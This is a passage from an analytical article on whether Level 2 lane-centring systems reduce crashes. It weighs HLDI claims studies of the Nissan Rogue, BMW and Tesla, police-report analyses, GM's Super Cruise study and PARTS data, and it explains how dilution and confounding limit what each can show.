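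HLDI can still measure the gain from an upgrade by comparing one version of a system with the next, as it has done for successive generations of Subaru's EyeSight. But estimates of the benefit of having AEB at all will have to come from cars built while it was still optional, and the AEB on most of those cars was worse than what Mazda and others sell now.

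## Claims studies of Level 2 systems

Almost no comparison cars remain for studies of AEB, but many buyers still choose whether to pay for Level 2 systems. HLDI can therefore compare cars that have lane centring with similar cars that lack it, using the same kind of regression as in the Mazda study. *The Road to Automation from an Insurance Perspective* (Moore and Wakeman, 2022) lists four such studies, of Tesla's Autopilot, BMW's Driving Assistance Plus, Audi's Traffic Jam Assist and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The Audi study covered one model year of two models, which is almost certainly too little data to reveal an effect of a few per cent. Most of the evidence comes from the Nissan and BMW studies, and neither shows a clear gain from adding lane centring.

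### Nissan: an early benefit that faded

The Nissan Rogue offers the cleanest comparison. ProPILOT Assist adds lane centring to the car's ACC. On the 2018 Rogue it was a separate option on the most expensive version, which already had ACC and the emergency features, so the regression could compare owners who paid for lane centring with owners of nearly the same car who did not.

HLDI's *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (2019) was the first study to estimate the effect of a Level 2 system separately from the features sold with it. It covered 462,235 insured vehicle years of 2017–18 Rogues. The table gives the change in claim frequency for each feature after adjusting for the others, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

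| Coverage | AEB | ACC | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | −2.0% (−5.7 to +1.8) | +1.9% (−2.3 to +6.3) | −1.1% (−8.9 to +7.3) |
| PDL | −8.6% (−14.0 to −2.9) | +4.3% (−2.4 to +11.4) | −11.9% (−23.2 to +1.1) |
| BI | −5.6% (−23.3 to +16.1) | +8.2% (−14.8 to +37.4) | −43.0% (−70.3 to +9.5) |
| MedPay | +9.9% (−8.6 to +32.0) | −15.0% (−31.5 to +5.3) | −30.2% (−58.0 to +16.0) |
| PIP | +1.0% (−10.0 to +13.3) | +7.8% (−5.0 to +22.3) | −27.8% (−46.7 to −2.1) |

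Every figure in the ProPILOT column is negative, and the PIP result is statistically significant. HLDI called this early evidence that the system was preventing crashes.

The estimates are too large to take at face value. By Moore's figure in the first section, lane departures and rear-end collisions on interstates make up about 6% of all crashes. A system that was always on and prevented them all would cut claims by about 6%, half the 12% in the PDL row. Drivers can also use ProPILOT on other roads with clear lane lines, so the limit could be higher than 6%, but they mostly use such systems on motorways. The 43% fall in BI claims is about two and a half times HLDI's pooled figure for forward collision warning, which works on every kind of road.

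Chance could easily produce numbers like these. ProPILOT cars made up 2% of the exposure, or just under 9,000 insured vehicle years according to an HLDI (2019) news release on its BMW research. The regression's baseline of roughly 7 collision claims per 100 cars a year implies about 600 claims for these cars. A count that size varies by about 8% either way by chance alone, and the collision interval in the table is almost exactly that wide. Injury claims are much rarer, so their intervals are wider.

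HLDI saw little reason to expect lane centring to do much better than lane departure warning and prevention, which had not consistently reduced claims in its earlier studies. It suggested that ProPILOT might reduce claims indirectly, by getting people to use ACC more. In a field test with a 2017 Volvo S90, drivers used the Level 2 system three times as much as ACC alone.

That explanation requires ACC to prevent crashes, and the ACC column shows no sign that it does. HLDI noted that ACC always came with a lane departure feature on these Rogues, which may have blurred the estimate. By contrast, in a companion study of the Nissan Altima, Murano and Sentra, where ACC was easier to isolate, it was associated with 8% fewer PDL claims and 17% fewer BI claims, both statistically significant.

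HLDI updated the study in 2021 with another model year. Exposure grew to 698,911 insured vehicle years. Cars with ProPILOT made up 6% of that, or about 42,000 vehicle years, more than four times as many as before. Cars with AEB alone had 7.8% fewer PDL claims than cars with none of these features, and cars with AEB, ACC and ProPILOT had 5.6% fewer. According to the trade publication AutoInformed, HLDI concluded that collision warning and AEB gave an 8% benefit and that ACC and ProPILOT added nothing further.

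In 2019 HLDI reported the extra effect of each feature, and in 2021 the effect of the whole package. Multiplying the 2019 figures gives a comparable estimate of 0.914 × 1.043 × 0.881 = 0.84, or 16% fewer PDL claims for a Rogue with all three features. The 2021 report found a reduction of 5.6% for the same package. The 2019 figures imply that ACC and ProPILOT together removed about 8% of the PDL claims left after AEB, while the 2021 figures imply that they increased those claims by about 2%.

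Neither of those differences is reliable. The 2021 interval for collision claims with the full package runs from 5.4% fewer to 8.1% more, so the study is consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm. The promising estimate in the 2019 report shrank as the data grew, as large estimates from small samples usually do, so that report is no longer good evidence that ProPILOT prevents crashes.

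### BMW: a large drop that may belong to the brakes

HLDI has far more data on BMWs. Its *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) covered 8,021,349 insured vehicle years, including BMW's Mini models. BMW sold its front crash features in four packages, each of which included everything in the previous one. HLDI compared cars with each package to cars with none of these features.

| Package | What it adds | Collision claims | PDL claims | BI claims |
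|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Alerts | Collision and lane departure warnings | +1.2% (−3.5 to +6.1) | +2.7% (−4.7 to +10.7) | +6.9% (−12.4 to +30.4) |
| Forward Alerts/Automatic Braking | AEB | −7.0% (−8.9 to −5.1) | −12.8% (−15.8 to −9.6) | −18.9% (−26.3 to −10.8) |
| Driving Assistance | ACC | −6.7% (−13.6 to +0.7) | −24.7% (−34.8 to −13.0) | −25.9% (−48.8 to +7.1) |
| Driving Assistance Plus | Lane steering, front cross-traffic alert | −8.6% (−11.2 to −5.9) | −25.0% (−28.8 to −21.0) | −31.0% (−39.9 to −20.7) |

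We can't safely conclude from the table's PDL column that ACC doubles the benefit of AEB or that lane steering adds nothing, although the figures seem to show both.

The cars with ACC also had BMW's better AEB, which worked in many rear-end crashes where the basic version could not. HLDI's release on the first version of the study mentions in passing that the Driving Assistance package came with "upgraded versions" of the warnings and AEB.

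Going from BMW's basic AEB package to Driving Assistance cuts PDL claims by a further 14% (0.753 ÷ 0.872 = 0.86). Mazda's step from Bundle C to Bundle D, which improved the AEB but added neither ACC nor lane centring, also cut them by 14%. The match is partly luck, given the margins of error on both figures. Still, better braking could account for the whole BMW reduction, and it is the more natural explanation, because most PDL claims arise where few drivers would be using cruise control. The claims data can't be used to separate the effect of better braking from that of ACC and lane centring.

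The difference between 24.7% and 25.0% is a very uncertain estimate of what lane steering adds. Fewer than 1% of the cars had Driving Assistance without the Plus package. In the first version of the study, that group had around 30,000 insured vehicle years, against about 120,000 for the Plus package. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the Plus features reduced PDL claims by an estimated further 0.4%, with an interval from roughly 15% fewer to 16% more. For collision claims, the estimated further reduction is 2%, with an interval from about 10% fewer to 6% more. Both intervals are wide enough to include a useful benefit.

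Two other results show how much estimates from a group this small can vary. In the first study, cars with Driving Assistance had 37% fewer BI claims and cars with the Plus package had 29% fewer, which would suggest that lane steering made injuries more common. After the update, the figures were 26% and 31%, reversing the order. The Forward Alerts group, which was about the same size in the first study, had slightly more claims than cars with no features. Collision warnings from other makers cut PDL claims by about 9%, and HLDI could only call the BMW result puzzling and suggest more data.

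Front cross-traffic alert also confounds the results for the Plus package. It warns of vehicles approaching from the side when the driver pulls forward out of a parking space or a blind exit, so it could prevent some low-speed claims where lane steering does nothing. In HLDI's release on the first study, Moore said that both advanced packages clearly reduced claims but that the particular contribution of lane centring and the cross-traffic alert remained unclear. That is still the fairest summary of the BMW data, which support better front crash prevention but barely measure the value of lane steering.

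HLDI's 2009 study of Mercedes cars with Distronic, an early ACC system, had the same difficulty. It found 5% fewer collision claims and 8% fewer PDL claims, but Distronic included a forward collision warning, and HLDI later concluded from other makers' cars that the warning had probably caused most of the reduction.

### Tesla before and after Autopilot

Tesla owners bought their cars partly for Autopilot, so their claims seem an obvious place to look for an effect of Level 2, but it is hard to find comparable cars. HLDI (2016) compared electric cars with conventional ones of similar size and price. Electric cars as a group had 19% fewer collision claims, but the Tesla Model S had 31% more, and 37% more after adjusting for mileage. HLDI suspected that people drove the Model S differently, in ways that the records of age, marital status and address could not capture. A 31% difference between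 the drivers of two cars would hide any plausible effect of lane centring.

HLDI therefore compared Teslas with other Teslas, as IIHS's *Reality check* (2018) describes. Model S cars from 2014–16 carried the first version of Tesla's sensors, and earlier ones did not. Cars with the sensors had 11% fewer PDL claims and 21% fewer BI claims, in line with the effects of AEB and collision warning on other makes. They also had 29% more MedPay claims and 39% more PIP claims, which means more injuries inside the Tesla. IIHS had no explanation for this increase.

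HLDI tried to isolate Autopilot's effect by using the dates on which Tesla added features over the air. Cars with the sensors gained collision warning and ACC in January 2015, AEB and blind spot warning in March, and Autopilot with its related steering features in October. HLDI compared claims from the nine months before October with claims afterwards. Collision claims fell by 13%, and claims under the other four coverages did not change.

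This is the one Level 2 result with a clear drop after the system arrived, and it has several weaknesses:

- Autopilot was an option, and HLDI could not tell which cars had bought it. The "after" group includes cars that never had it.
- The "before" period contains about two months in which the cars had no AEB, so a little of the improvement may belong to that.
- The update that brought Autopilot also brought side-collision avoidance, an emergency feature.
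- The cars and their owners were nine months older. A driver who has had time to learn the size and power of a new Model S may scrape it less often, whatever the software does.

The pattern across coverages is also odd, because PDL claims should have fallen if ACC were keeping Teslas from running into the cars ahead. A drop in collision claims alone suggests fewer crashes in which the Tesla hit a barrier, a kerb or a pole. Lane centring might prevent some of those crashes on motorways, but they are too rare there to make up 13% of all collision claims. Moore told IIHS at the time that a better answer would need data on how many Teslas had Autopilot and how often drivers used it. Tesla's figures per mile driven with the system on provide some of that data but have different problems.

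### How dilution hides a working system

These studies share a limit that more careful modelling would not remove. The effect of lane departure features on total claims depended on how many drivers had left them on. The effect of Level 2 systems depends instead on the share of driving done with lane centring on, because drivers turn it on for part of a trip.

Take a group of cars that would have *N* crashes without the system. Let *a* be the addressable share, the fraction of those crashes that are of a type and on a kind of road the system could affect. Let *u* be the share of the addressable crashes that would have happened while the system was on, and *e* the proportion of those that it prevents. The crashes that remain fall into three groups:

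$$N(1-a) \;+\; N a (1-u) \;+\; N a u (1-e) \;=\; N(1 - a\,u\,e)$$

The terms on the left are the crashes the system could never have affected, the ones that happen while it is off, and the ones that happen in spite of it. Subtracting the total from *N* and dividing by *N* gives

$$\text{measured effect} \approx \text{addressable share} \times \text{share of use} \times \text{effect when used}$$

If a system can address 6% of crashes, is on for half of the relevant miles, and halves those crashes while it is on, total crashes fall by 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.015, or 1.5%. Halving crashes would be a very large effect by the standards of road safety, but insurers would receive only three fewer claims in every 200.

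This estimate is a little generous because it uses the share of miles driven with the system on in place of the share of crashes. If drivers turn the system on in light traffic and good weather, and off when the road gets difficult, then a system that is on for half of the miles is on for fewer than half of the crashes.

The 2021 Nissan interval for collision claims, which ran from −5.4% to +8.1%, is too wide to distinguish a 1.5% reduction from zero. On the log scale that HLDI's regression uses, it extends 0.067 on either side of its centre. An interval centred on −1.5% can extend no more than 0.015 if it is to exclude zero, so it would have to be 4.4 times narrower. Because an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the exposure, that would take 4.4 squared, or about twenty, times as much exposure. Twenty times 698,911 is about 14 million insured vehicle years, all from three model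 years of one Nissan. The Mazda study, with nine model years, had 11.3 million.

Even a study of that size would have only a 50% chance of detecting a true effect of 1.5%, because half of such studies would produce an estimate closer to zero and miss the significance threshold. Researchers usually want an 80% chance, which would take about forty times the original exposure.

The same calculation for other assumptions is below, always with a 6% addressable share.

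| Share of use | Effect when used | Change in total claims | Exposure needed, relative to the 2021 Nissan study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% fewer crashes | −0.3% | About 490 times |
| 20% | 50% fewer crashes | −0.6% | About 120 times |
| 50% | 50% fewer crashes | −1.5% | About 20 times |
| 100% | 50% fewer crashes | −3% | About 5 times |
| 100% | Every addressable crash prevented | −6% | Slightly more than the same |

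As the last row shows, even a perfect system that never switched off would have narrowly missed statistical significance in the 2021 study.

The multiples assume that the extra data have the same mix as before, and a better-designed comparison would need less data. The ProPILOT cars in the 2021 study probably filed close to 3,000 collision claims, enough by themselves to give an interval of about ±3.6%. The actual interval was nearly twice that wide, presumably because the features came in overlapping packages and some of the comparison groups were small. With ample, well-matched comparison cars, about six times the exposure might be enough to detect a 1.5% effect. Whether such cars exist depends on Nissan's sales mix, which HLDI does not control.

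### How much owners use it

The share of use is the least certain of the three terms, and claims records contain nothing about it. It depends on where the systems work and whether drivers like them.

The systems work only under certain conditions. ProPILOT steers only when the camera can see lane lines and the car detects hands on the wheel. Below 37 mph it also needs a vehicle ahead to follow. It pauses whenever the driver signals, and it is unavailable when the wipers are running at low or high speed, so it can't help in steady rain, when the road is more dangerous than usual. Cadillac's Super Cruise is more limited, since it works only on roads the maker has mapped.

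How well a system steers also affects whether drivers use it. For the newsletter issue that described the Tesla results, IIHS engineers tested five Level 2 cars on open roads. A 2017 BMW 5 series with the Plus package's lane steering stayed in its lane on 3 of 16 curve runs, and the system tended to switch itself off rather than cross the line. On hills, where the crest hides the lane markings, it failed on all 14 valid runs. A 2018 Tesla Model 3 stayed in its lane on all 18 curve runs and all but one of the hill runs, but it slowed down unnecessarily 12 times in 180 miles of driving, seven of them because of tree shadows.

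IIHS noted that drivers who find the car's braking erratic may stop using ACC and lose whatever safety it offers. This problem seems to be bigger for lane centring. In Moore and Wakeman's slides, drivers of five Level 2 cars, including a BMW, a Tesla and a Volvo, trusted ACC to manage speed and distance more than they trusted the car to steer.

The BMW tests are also evidence about the system's effect while it is in use. If a lane-centring system fails to follow a bend, the car stays in its lane only if the driver steers, and a driver who is steering would probably have stayed in the lane without the system. HLDI's BMW data come mostly from cars older than the one IIHS tested, and there is no reason to think their steering was better. Newer systems may do more for safety, but few have the millions of insured years that a claims study needs.

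### No effect, or too small to see

Claims studies would produce much the same results whether lane centring prevented none of the crashes it could address or half of them. HLDI has considered both possibilities, and its emphasis has changed over time.

In 2019 HLDI leaned towards dilution as the explanation. Moore, quoted in its BMW release, suggested that the Plus package added little because drivers must switch it on and are meant to use it only on freeways, which are safer than other roads. The Nissan report of the same year went further and said that the true effect of ACC and ProPILOT might be "much greater than the effect observed". If the observed effect is real, that is right for the effect while the system is on. But dilution doesn't make the report's 12% estimate for PDL claims plausible, because that estimate was already larger than the addressable crashes allow.

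HLDI became more sceptical after the 2021 Nissan data. AutoInformed quotes it as saying that the extra benefits of continuous control are theoretical and that there is little evidence of them in the BMW and Nissan studies.

The data support a narrower conclusion than either position. They rule out a second benefit from Level 2 on the scale of AEB, because a further 10% fall in the Rogue's collision claims would have shown. They provide very little evidence about how the system affects crash risk while it is on. An insurer deciding what to charge can reasonably ignore that effect, since a saving of 1.5% on the total is hardly worth a discount. But for a driver about to use lane centring on a four-hour motorway trip, only the effect during those four hours matters.

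Dilution can explain why claims data show no harm from Level 2 systems as easily as it can explain why they show no benefit. If lane centring made drivers less attentive and their crashes with the system on rose by half, then with the same 6% and the same half of the miles, total claims would rise by only 1.5%, well inside the Nissan interval. The lack of a visible increase in claims is therefore no reassurance about the safety of Level 2.

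More insured vehicle years alone will not settle this soon, but excluding irrelevant crashes works much faster. If researchers could count only motorway rear-end collisions and lane departures, the addressable share in the formula would rise from 6% to nearly 100%, and the 1.5% effect would become 25%. Insurers' records don't include the type of road or crash, but police reports do, and Cicchino used them to sort the crashes of the same Nissans and BMWs.

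## Police crash reports sorted by road and crash type

Police crash reports record much of what insurance claims leave out, including the location, the speed limit, the light conditions, the driver's age and the point of impact on each car. They also give each car's VIN, so researchers can look up its equipment, as HLDI does for claims.

Drivers often settle small crashes without calling the police, so minor crashes are scarcer in police data than in claims. If a feature turns a serious crash into a bump nobody reports, it will look as if it prevented the crash. States also use different police forms. Some record the point of impact on a grid of eight positions and others on 12 or 16, so researchers have to convert them all to one code before pooling the data. The forms also don't show whether lane centring was on.

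### Crashes per mile for the same Nissans and BMWs

Cicchino searched police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 for the 2017–19 Rogues and 2013–17 BMWs that HLDI had studied. She kept rear-end crashes, in which the study car ran into the car ahead, and lane departure crashes, in which it ran off the road alone or sideswiped a car going the same way. She left out cars that were changing lanes, merging or turning, because those drivers had probably meant to leave the lane. She also left out head-on crashes, since motorways have barriers down the middle.

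To find the type of road, she matched each crash's coordinates to a federal road map and accepted a match within 18 metres. Her main analysis covers interstates, freeways and other limited-access roads, called motorways below.

HLDI estimated exposure from odometer readings in CARFAX, dividing the miles between two readings for a car by the days between them. It averaged these daily miles over cars with the same features, state, model year and type of driver, then multiplied by the number of days that such cars were insured. This gives about 820 million miles for Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, counting driving on all roads.

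The regression resembles HLDI's, with miles in place of insured vehicle years, but it makes a different assumption about how much the counts vary:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_i) = \mu_i + \alpha \mu_i^2$$

*Y* and μ are again the actual and predicted counts for group *i*, and the formula makes this a negative binomial regression. A Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean. Crash counts usually vary more than that, because drivers of the same age and sex in the same state still differ. The term α lets the variance exceed the mean, which widens the confidence intervals. The results are rate ratios, so 0.74 means 26% fewer crashes per mile.

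### The Rogue on motorways and on slow streets

Rogues with AEB alone had 49% fewer rear-end crashes on motorways than Rogues without it. The table shows the apparent added effect of ProPILOT by comparing cars that had it with cars that had only the matching emergency feature, which is AEB for rear-end crashes and lane departure prevention for lane departures. The differences are adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender.

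| Crash type and road | Emergency feature only: crashes (per 100 million miles) | With ProPILOT: crashes (per 100 million miles) | Adjusted difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, motorways | 422 (11.7) | 73 (8.9) | −26% | −45% to 0% |
| Rear-end, limits of 35 mph or less | 432 (12.0) | 54 (6.6) | −43% | −59% to −20% |
| Lane departure, motorways | 204 (11.2) | 69 (8.5) | −25% | −44% to 0% |
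| Lane departure, limits of 35 mph or less | 211 (11.5) | 64 (7.8) | −31% | −49% to −7% |
| Lane departure, motorways by day | 123 (6.7) | 48 (5.9) | −13% | Not significant |
| Lane departure, motorways in the dark, at dawn or at dusk | 81 (4.4) | 21 (2.6) | −43% | −65% to −6% |

On their own, the motorway rows for all hours look like evidence of the benefit that claims data could not reveal. The Rogue's reductions of 26% and 25% match the 25% expected of a system that is on for half of the miles and halves crashes while it is on. The reduction appears in both of the crash types that ACC and lane centring are supposed to prevent. A researcher who looked only at these rows would have reported that ProPILOT prevents about a quarter of the crashes that the emergency features don't, and would have blamed the p-values of 0.050 and 0.053 on a shortage of data instead of treating them as a warning.

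The slow roads are a negative control, because ProPILOT's steering is limited there and drivers rarely switch the system on. If the system had caused the motorway reductions, owners of Rogues with ProPILOT should have crashed on slow roads about as often as other Rogue owners. Instead they had 43% fewer rear-end crashes and 31% fewer lane departures there, and both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.001 and 0.016). Something other than ProPILOT reduced these cars' crashes on slow roads, and it presumably did so on motorways too.

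The table doesn't establish that the reduction was larger on slow roads. Each ProPILOT figure is based on fewer than 75 crashes, and the difference between 26% and 43% could easily be due to chance. The clear reduction on slow roads still counts against ProPILOT, because there should be almost none there.

Rogues with ACC and AEB but no lane centring had 10% fewer rear-end crashes on motorways than Rogues with AEB alone, and Moore's slides show a 7% difference on slow roads. So the unexplained advantage is mostly in the cars with ProPILOT rather than in well-equipped Rogues generally.

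### Headlights, roads or drivers

The split by light suggests that headlights may be one explanation. Most Rogues of those years had headlights that IIHS rated poor, unless the buyer chose a premium package. According to IIHS, Nissan's marketing materials showed that Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better lights, which were rated acceptable. Cicchino could not determine which headlights each car had.

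Headlights probably explain part of this, but they can't explain all of it. Other IIHS research found that acceptable-rated headlights cut single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15% compared with poor ones, far less than 43%. Headlights also do little to explain the rear-end crashes, since a driver can see the tail lights of the car ahead. The contrast between day and dark is uncertain too, because only 21 of the crashes in the dark involved a car with ProPILOT.

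ProPILOT buyers may also drive on different roads, for example if motorway commuters are more likely to pay for lane centring. Dividing their crashes on slow streets by their miles on all roads would then make those crashes look rare for reasons unrelated to safety. Motorway crashes would look too common, which would hide part of any real benefit. Cicchino lists the lack of mileage by road type among the study's limits, and it is the one that could most weaken the control.

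Suppose, for illustration, that other Rogue owners drive 30 of every 100 miles on motorways and 30 on slow roads. For the mix of roads to explain the whole 43% gap, ProPILOT owners would have to drive only 17 of every 100 miles on slow roads. If they drove the other 13 on motorways instead, they would do 43% more motorway driving than other owners, and the 26% fall in rear-end crashes per total mile would become a fall of about 48% per motorway mile.

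That is too good to believe. Cicchino cites a field test in which Volvo drivers had their Level 2 system on for 8% to 20% of motorway miles, depending on the version. At 20% use, even a perfect system would prevent only about a fifth of motorway crashes. Nobody knows how much Rogue owners used ProPILOT, but a 26% reduction looks high, and 48% would require far more use than that test found. The mix of roads may explain some of the slow-road gap, but surely not all of it.

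The remaining possible explanation is differences between drivers, which are large enough to account for the lower crash rates. Among Rogue drivers, those under 25 had about two and a half times the motorway crash rate of those aged 25 to 64, and men had 40% to 50% more crashes than women. The regression adjusts for age and gender but not for temperament, and people who choose the safest-sounding option may also keep a longer following distance. Cicchino concludes that the reason for the lower rates is unknown.

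### The BMWs

For BMWs, Cicchino studied only lane departure crashes, because the cars with partial automation also had better automatic emergency braking. Cars with Driving Assistant Plus had 11% fewer of these crashes on motorways than cars with lane departure prevention alone (confidence interval 32% fewer to 17% more). On slow roads they had 21% fewer, and neither difference was statistically significant. The pattern is similar to the Rogue's but weaker, with a reduction that is no smaller on slow roads, where the system is seldom on.

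The counts were small here too, with 72 motorway crashes among cars with partial automation and 3,601 among cars with no lane features. In the model, BMWs with automatic high beams had significantly more lane departure crashes (17%), which matches a puzzling result in HLDI's claims data. Automatic high beams are unlikely to cause these crashes, so both analyses left out something about those cars or their owners.

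The study supports Cicchino's conclusion that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, but it doesn't show that partial automation prevents none. IIHS's president, David Harkey, went further and compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats. He may be right, but the interval runs from 32% fewer crashes to 17% more, which is too wide to establish that.

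### Using other crashes as the denominator

Another way to measure how much each group of cars drives, called quasi-induced exposure, needs no mileage data. It counts crashes that the feature cannot affect, usually those in which the car is struck from behind. Being struck from behind depends mostly on how much a car is out in traffic and on the driver following it, so a group of cars that drives twice as much should be struck about twice as often, whatever equipment it has.

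*Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to Cadillac's hands-free system, which uses a camera to check that the driver is watching the road. General Motors paid for the study and employed three of its five authors; the other two were from the University of Michigan. The researchers compared Cadillacs that had Super Cruise with Cadillacs that had similar emergency features but no Super Cruise, using police reports from 12 states. Of the 2,351 crashes they found, only 276 were of a relevant type on a road where Super Cruise works, and 18 of those involved cars with Super Cruise.

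The counts for rear-end crashes on those roads work out as follows.

| | With Super Cruise | Without Super Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| The Cadillac ran into the car ahead | 2 | 51 |
| Another car ran into the back of the Cadillac | 7 | 108 |

The effect of the system is an odds ratio:

$$\frac{2/7}{51/108} = \frac{0.29}{0.47} = 0.61$$

A ratio below 1 means cars with the system ran into others less often than their exposure would predict. After adjusting for the driver, Leslie and colleagues got 0.60, or 40% fewer crashes. But the interval runs from 0.11 to 3.21, or from 89% fewer crashes to more than three times as many. One more crash in the top left cell would have moved the simple ratio from 0.61 to 0.91.

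The results for same-direction sideswipes suggested harm instead. The odds ratio was 1.85 when the control was cars struck from behind on the same roads. It fell to 1.07 when the control was sideswipes on other roads, because Super Cruise cars also had more sideswipes where the system doesn't work. Neither figure was significant, and the researchers thought the system was an unlikely cause. This is the same reasoning Cicchino used, applied here to an apparent harm.

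The result depends heavily on the choice of control crash, which should happen on the same roads as the crashes under study. Crashes in which another car hit the Cadillac from behind on a Super Cruise road are therefore a better control than slow-road crashes, even though there were only seven. If we used the Rogue's slow-road crashes as the control for its motorway crashes, the ratio would be 0.74 ÷ 0.57, or 1.30. ProPILOT would seem to raise motorway rear-end crashes by 30%, with an interval from about 17% fewer to twice as many. But the number of slow-road crashes depends partly on how much owners drive on slow roads, and if ProPILOT owners do less of that, the calculation makes their motorway record look worse than it is.

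Unlike Cicchino, General Motors could also check whether Super Cruise was on, using data transmitted by the cars. Eleven of the 18 crashes were of a type that the system might affect, and the data showed its status in eight. It was on at or near the time of one of the eight. Owners used Super Cruise for about 18% of their miles on suitable motorways, so if it made no difference to crashes, one would expect it to have been on in about 1.4 of the eight.

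The agreement means little, because eight crashes are too few to reveal a benefit. Even if Super Cruise had no effect, there would be a 20% chance that none of the eight happened with it on. The paper's power calculation assumed that Super Cruise cut the relevant crashes by 20% while on, that drivers used it for 20% of their miles, and that a quarter of the cars had it. The visible reduction would then be 4%, and an 80% chance of detecting it would take 14,542 relevant crashes.

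### The benchmark from many makers

Sample size is less of a problem for the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share equipment records with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. A non-profit, MITRE, holds and analyses the data. PARTS's *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) matched records on 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers to police reports from 16 states. It used quasi-induced exposure, again with cars struck from behind as the control.

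The table shows the adjusted results beside odds ratios calculated directly from the published counts, with no adjustment for the age of the car, the driver or the conditions. It gives every figure as a reduction.

| Feature | Crash type | Reduction in the raw counts | Reduction after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Ran into the car ahead | 58% | 49% (48% to 50%) |
| Lane departure warning | Left the road alone | 8% | 2% (−1% to 5%) |
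| Warning and lane departure prevention | Left the road alone | 32% | 5% (3% to 8%) |
| Warning, prevention and lane centring | Left the road alone | 40% | 4% (1% to 8%) |

The lane centring figure depends almost entirely on the adjustment, which barely affects the AEB figure. Cars with lane centring ran off the road far less often than cars without any lane feature, but they were newer and differed in size and drivers, and the regression attributes 36 of the 40 percentage points of difference to such factors. A slightly different adjustment could eliminate the remaining 4% or double it. For models from 2020 on, so few cars lacked the features that PARTS had to assume the earlier trend across model years had continued.

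Even so, cars with lane centring did no better than cars that had only lane departure prevention. PARTS also found that lane centring cars had their weakest results where the speed limit was above 65 mph, where drivers would be most likely to switch the system on, and it called its results by speed limit unintuitive. These findings are hard to reconcile with a large benefit. But the study counted crashes on all roads and had data only on each car's factory equipment, so a modest benefit on motorways might not show up in the total.

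The 49% estimate for AEB assumes that AEB doesn't change how often a car is hit from behind. A car that brakes hard automatically might well be hit more often, which would inflate the denominator and exaggerate the benefit. MITRE checked this for PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), using odometer readings from 8.6 million individual vehicles, whereas Cicchino had only group averages. Cars with AEB were struck from behind about as often per mile as cars without it, or less often. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* gives estimates of 50% fewer rear-end crashes by mileage and 48% fewer by the crash-based method.

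Two methods with different weaknesses therefore both find that rear-end crashes fall by about half. NHTSA puts the reduction in rear-end crashes with moderate or more serious injuries at 55%, so the benefit can't come only from small crashes that drivers stopped reporting. That reduction reaches 60% in the newest vehicle models, according to PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*.

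### Are the systems too old to matter?

Cicchino's study tested early designs, so its findings may not apply to current cars. The 2013 BMW and 2018 Rogue have different cameras and software from cars on sale now, and Cicchino says the systems do not represent what either maker currently offers. IIHS replied that the many years of data on these cars make the findings more compelling. More data make the estimates for these early systems more precise, but they don't show how newer systems perform.

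PARTS found that AEB prevented 46% of rear-end crashes in 2015–17 models and 52% in 2021–23 models, a statistically significant improvement. It found no significant change in the effectiveness of lane features between 2015–19 and 2020–23 models. Lane centring came closest to significance, at p = 0.07, so a modest change is possible. But the study included 17,819 road departures by cars with lane centring, so it should have detected a change from useless to very effective, unless drivers hardly used the feature.

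The evidence on hands-free systems is thinner. The Michigan study covers 2018–21 Cadillacs and is too small to show much. PARTS's August 2026 report, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, is more recent but stops at 2023 models, and its nine makers don't include Nissan, BMW or Tesla. It also doesn't estimate effectiveness. MITRE looked for conditions in which cars with a feature crashed more often than expected given their numbers. Cars with lane centring were overrepresented among road departures when the driver was 65 or older, and on roads with three lanes or with five or more. The systems may handle those situations badly, or older buyers may be more likely to own cars that have them. MITRE could not tell whether any system was on.

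Some reasons to expect a small effect apply to systems of any age. Motorway rear-end crashes and lane departures are a small share of all crashes. AEB has also improved, and now prevents more than half of the rear-end crashes that ACC might otherwise have avoided, which leaves fewer for Level 2 to prevent. Still, the crash records don't rule out that a newer system could do much better than ProPILOT did on the miles where it is on, particularly if drivers trust it enough to use it more.

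The method itself also causes delay. With 820 million miles of ProPILOT driving, the Rogue analysis could barely detect a 26% reduction. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction, it would need about 16 times as many miles, or 13 billion, and a comparison group larger by the same factor. At 12,000 miles a year, that is more than a million cars driving with the same system for a year. Carmakers often update their software in less time than it takes to collect and code the police reports. Counting only the crashes and miles that occur with the system on would shorten the wait, but carmakers hold the records of use.

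## Crash and claim rates per mile with the system switched on

Insurers and the police rarely know whether lane centring was on when a car crashed, but a carmaker whose cars send data back to it can know. It can divide the crashes that happened with the system on by the miles covered with it on, do the same for manual driving, and compare the two:

$$\text{rate ratio} = \frac{\text{crashes with the system on} \,/\, \text{miles with it on}}{\text{crashes with it off} \,/\, \text{miles with it off}}$$

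Measuring rates per mile with the system switched on avoids the dilution in the claims studies. A system that halves crashes while it is on has a crash-rate ratio of about 0.5 compared with similar miles of manual driving, even if it lowers total claims by only 1.5%. A few dozen crashes are enough to detect a ratio that low.

It is hard to find similar miles to compare, though. In the studies by HLDI and Cicchino, buyers chose the system once, at the dealership, but here drivers choose again every few minutes. They switch lane centring on for clear motorways and off for junctions, roadworks and snow. They drive the harder miles manually, so a system that had no effect would still seem to prevent crashes.

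Drivers also take over just before some crashes. If a car steers towards a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel a moment too late, the system is off at the time of impact. Carmakers therefore count a crash against the system if it was on within some number of seconds beforehand. A crash outside that window counts as manual driving, which lowers the system's crash rate and raises the manual rate. When a takeover succeeds, there is no crash to count, so the rate measures the car and driver together. That is the right thing to measure for a supervised system, but it doesn't show how the car would do alone.

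### The 40% drop after Autosteer

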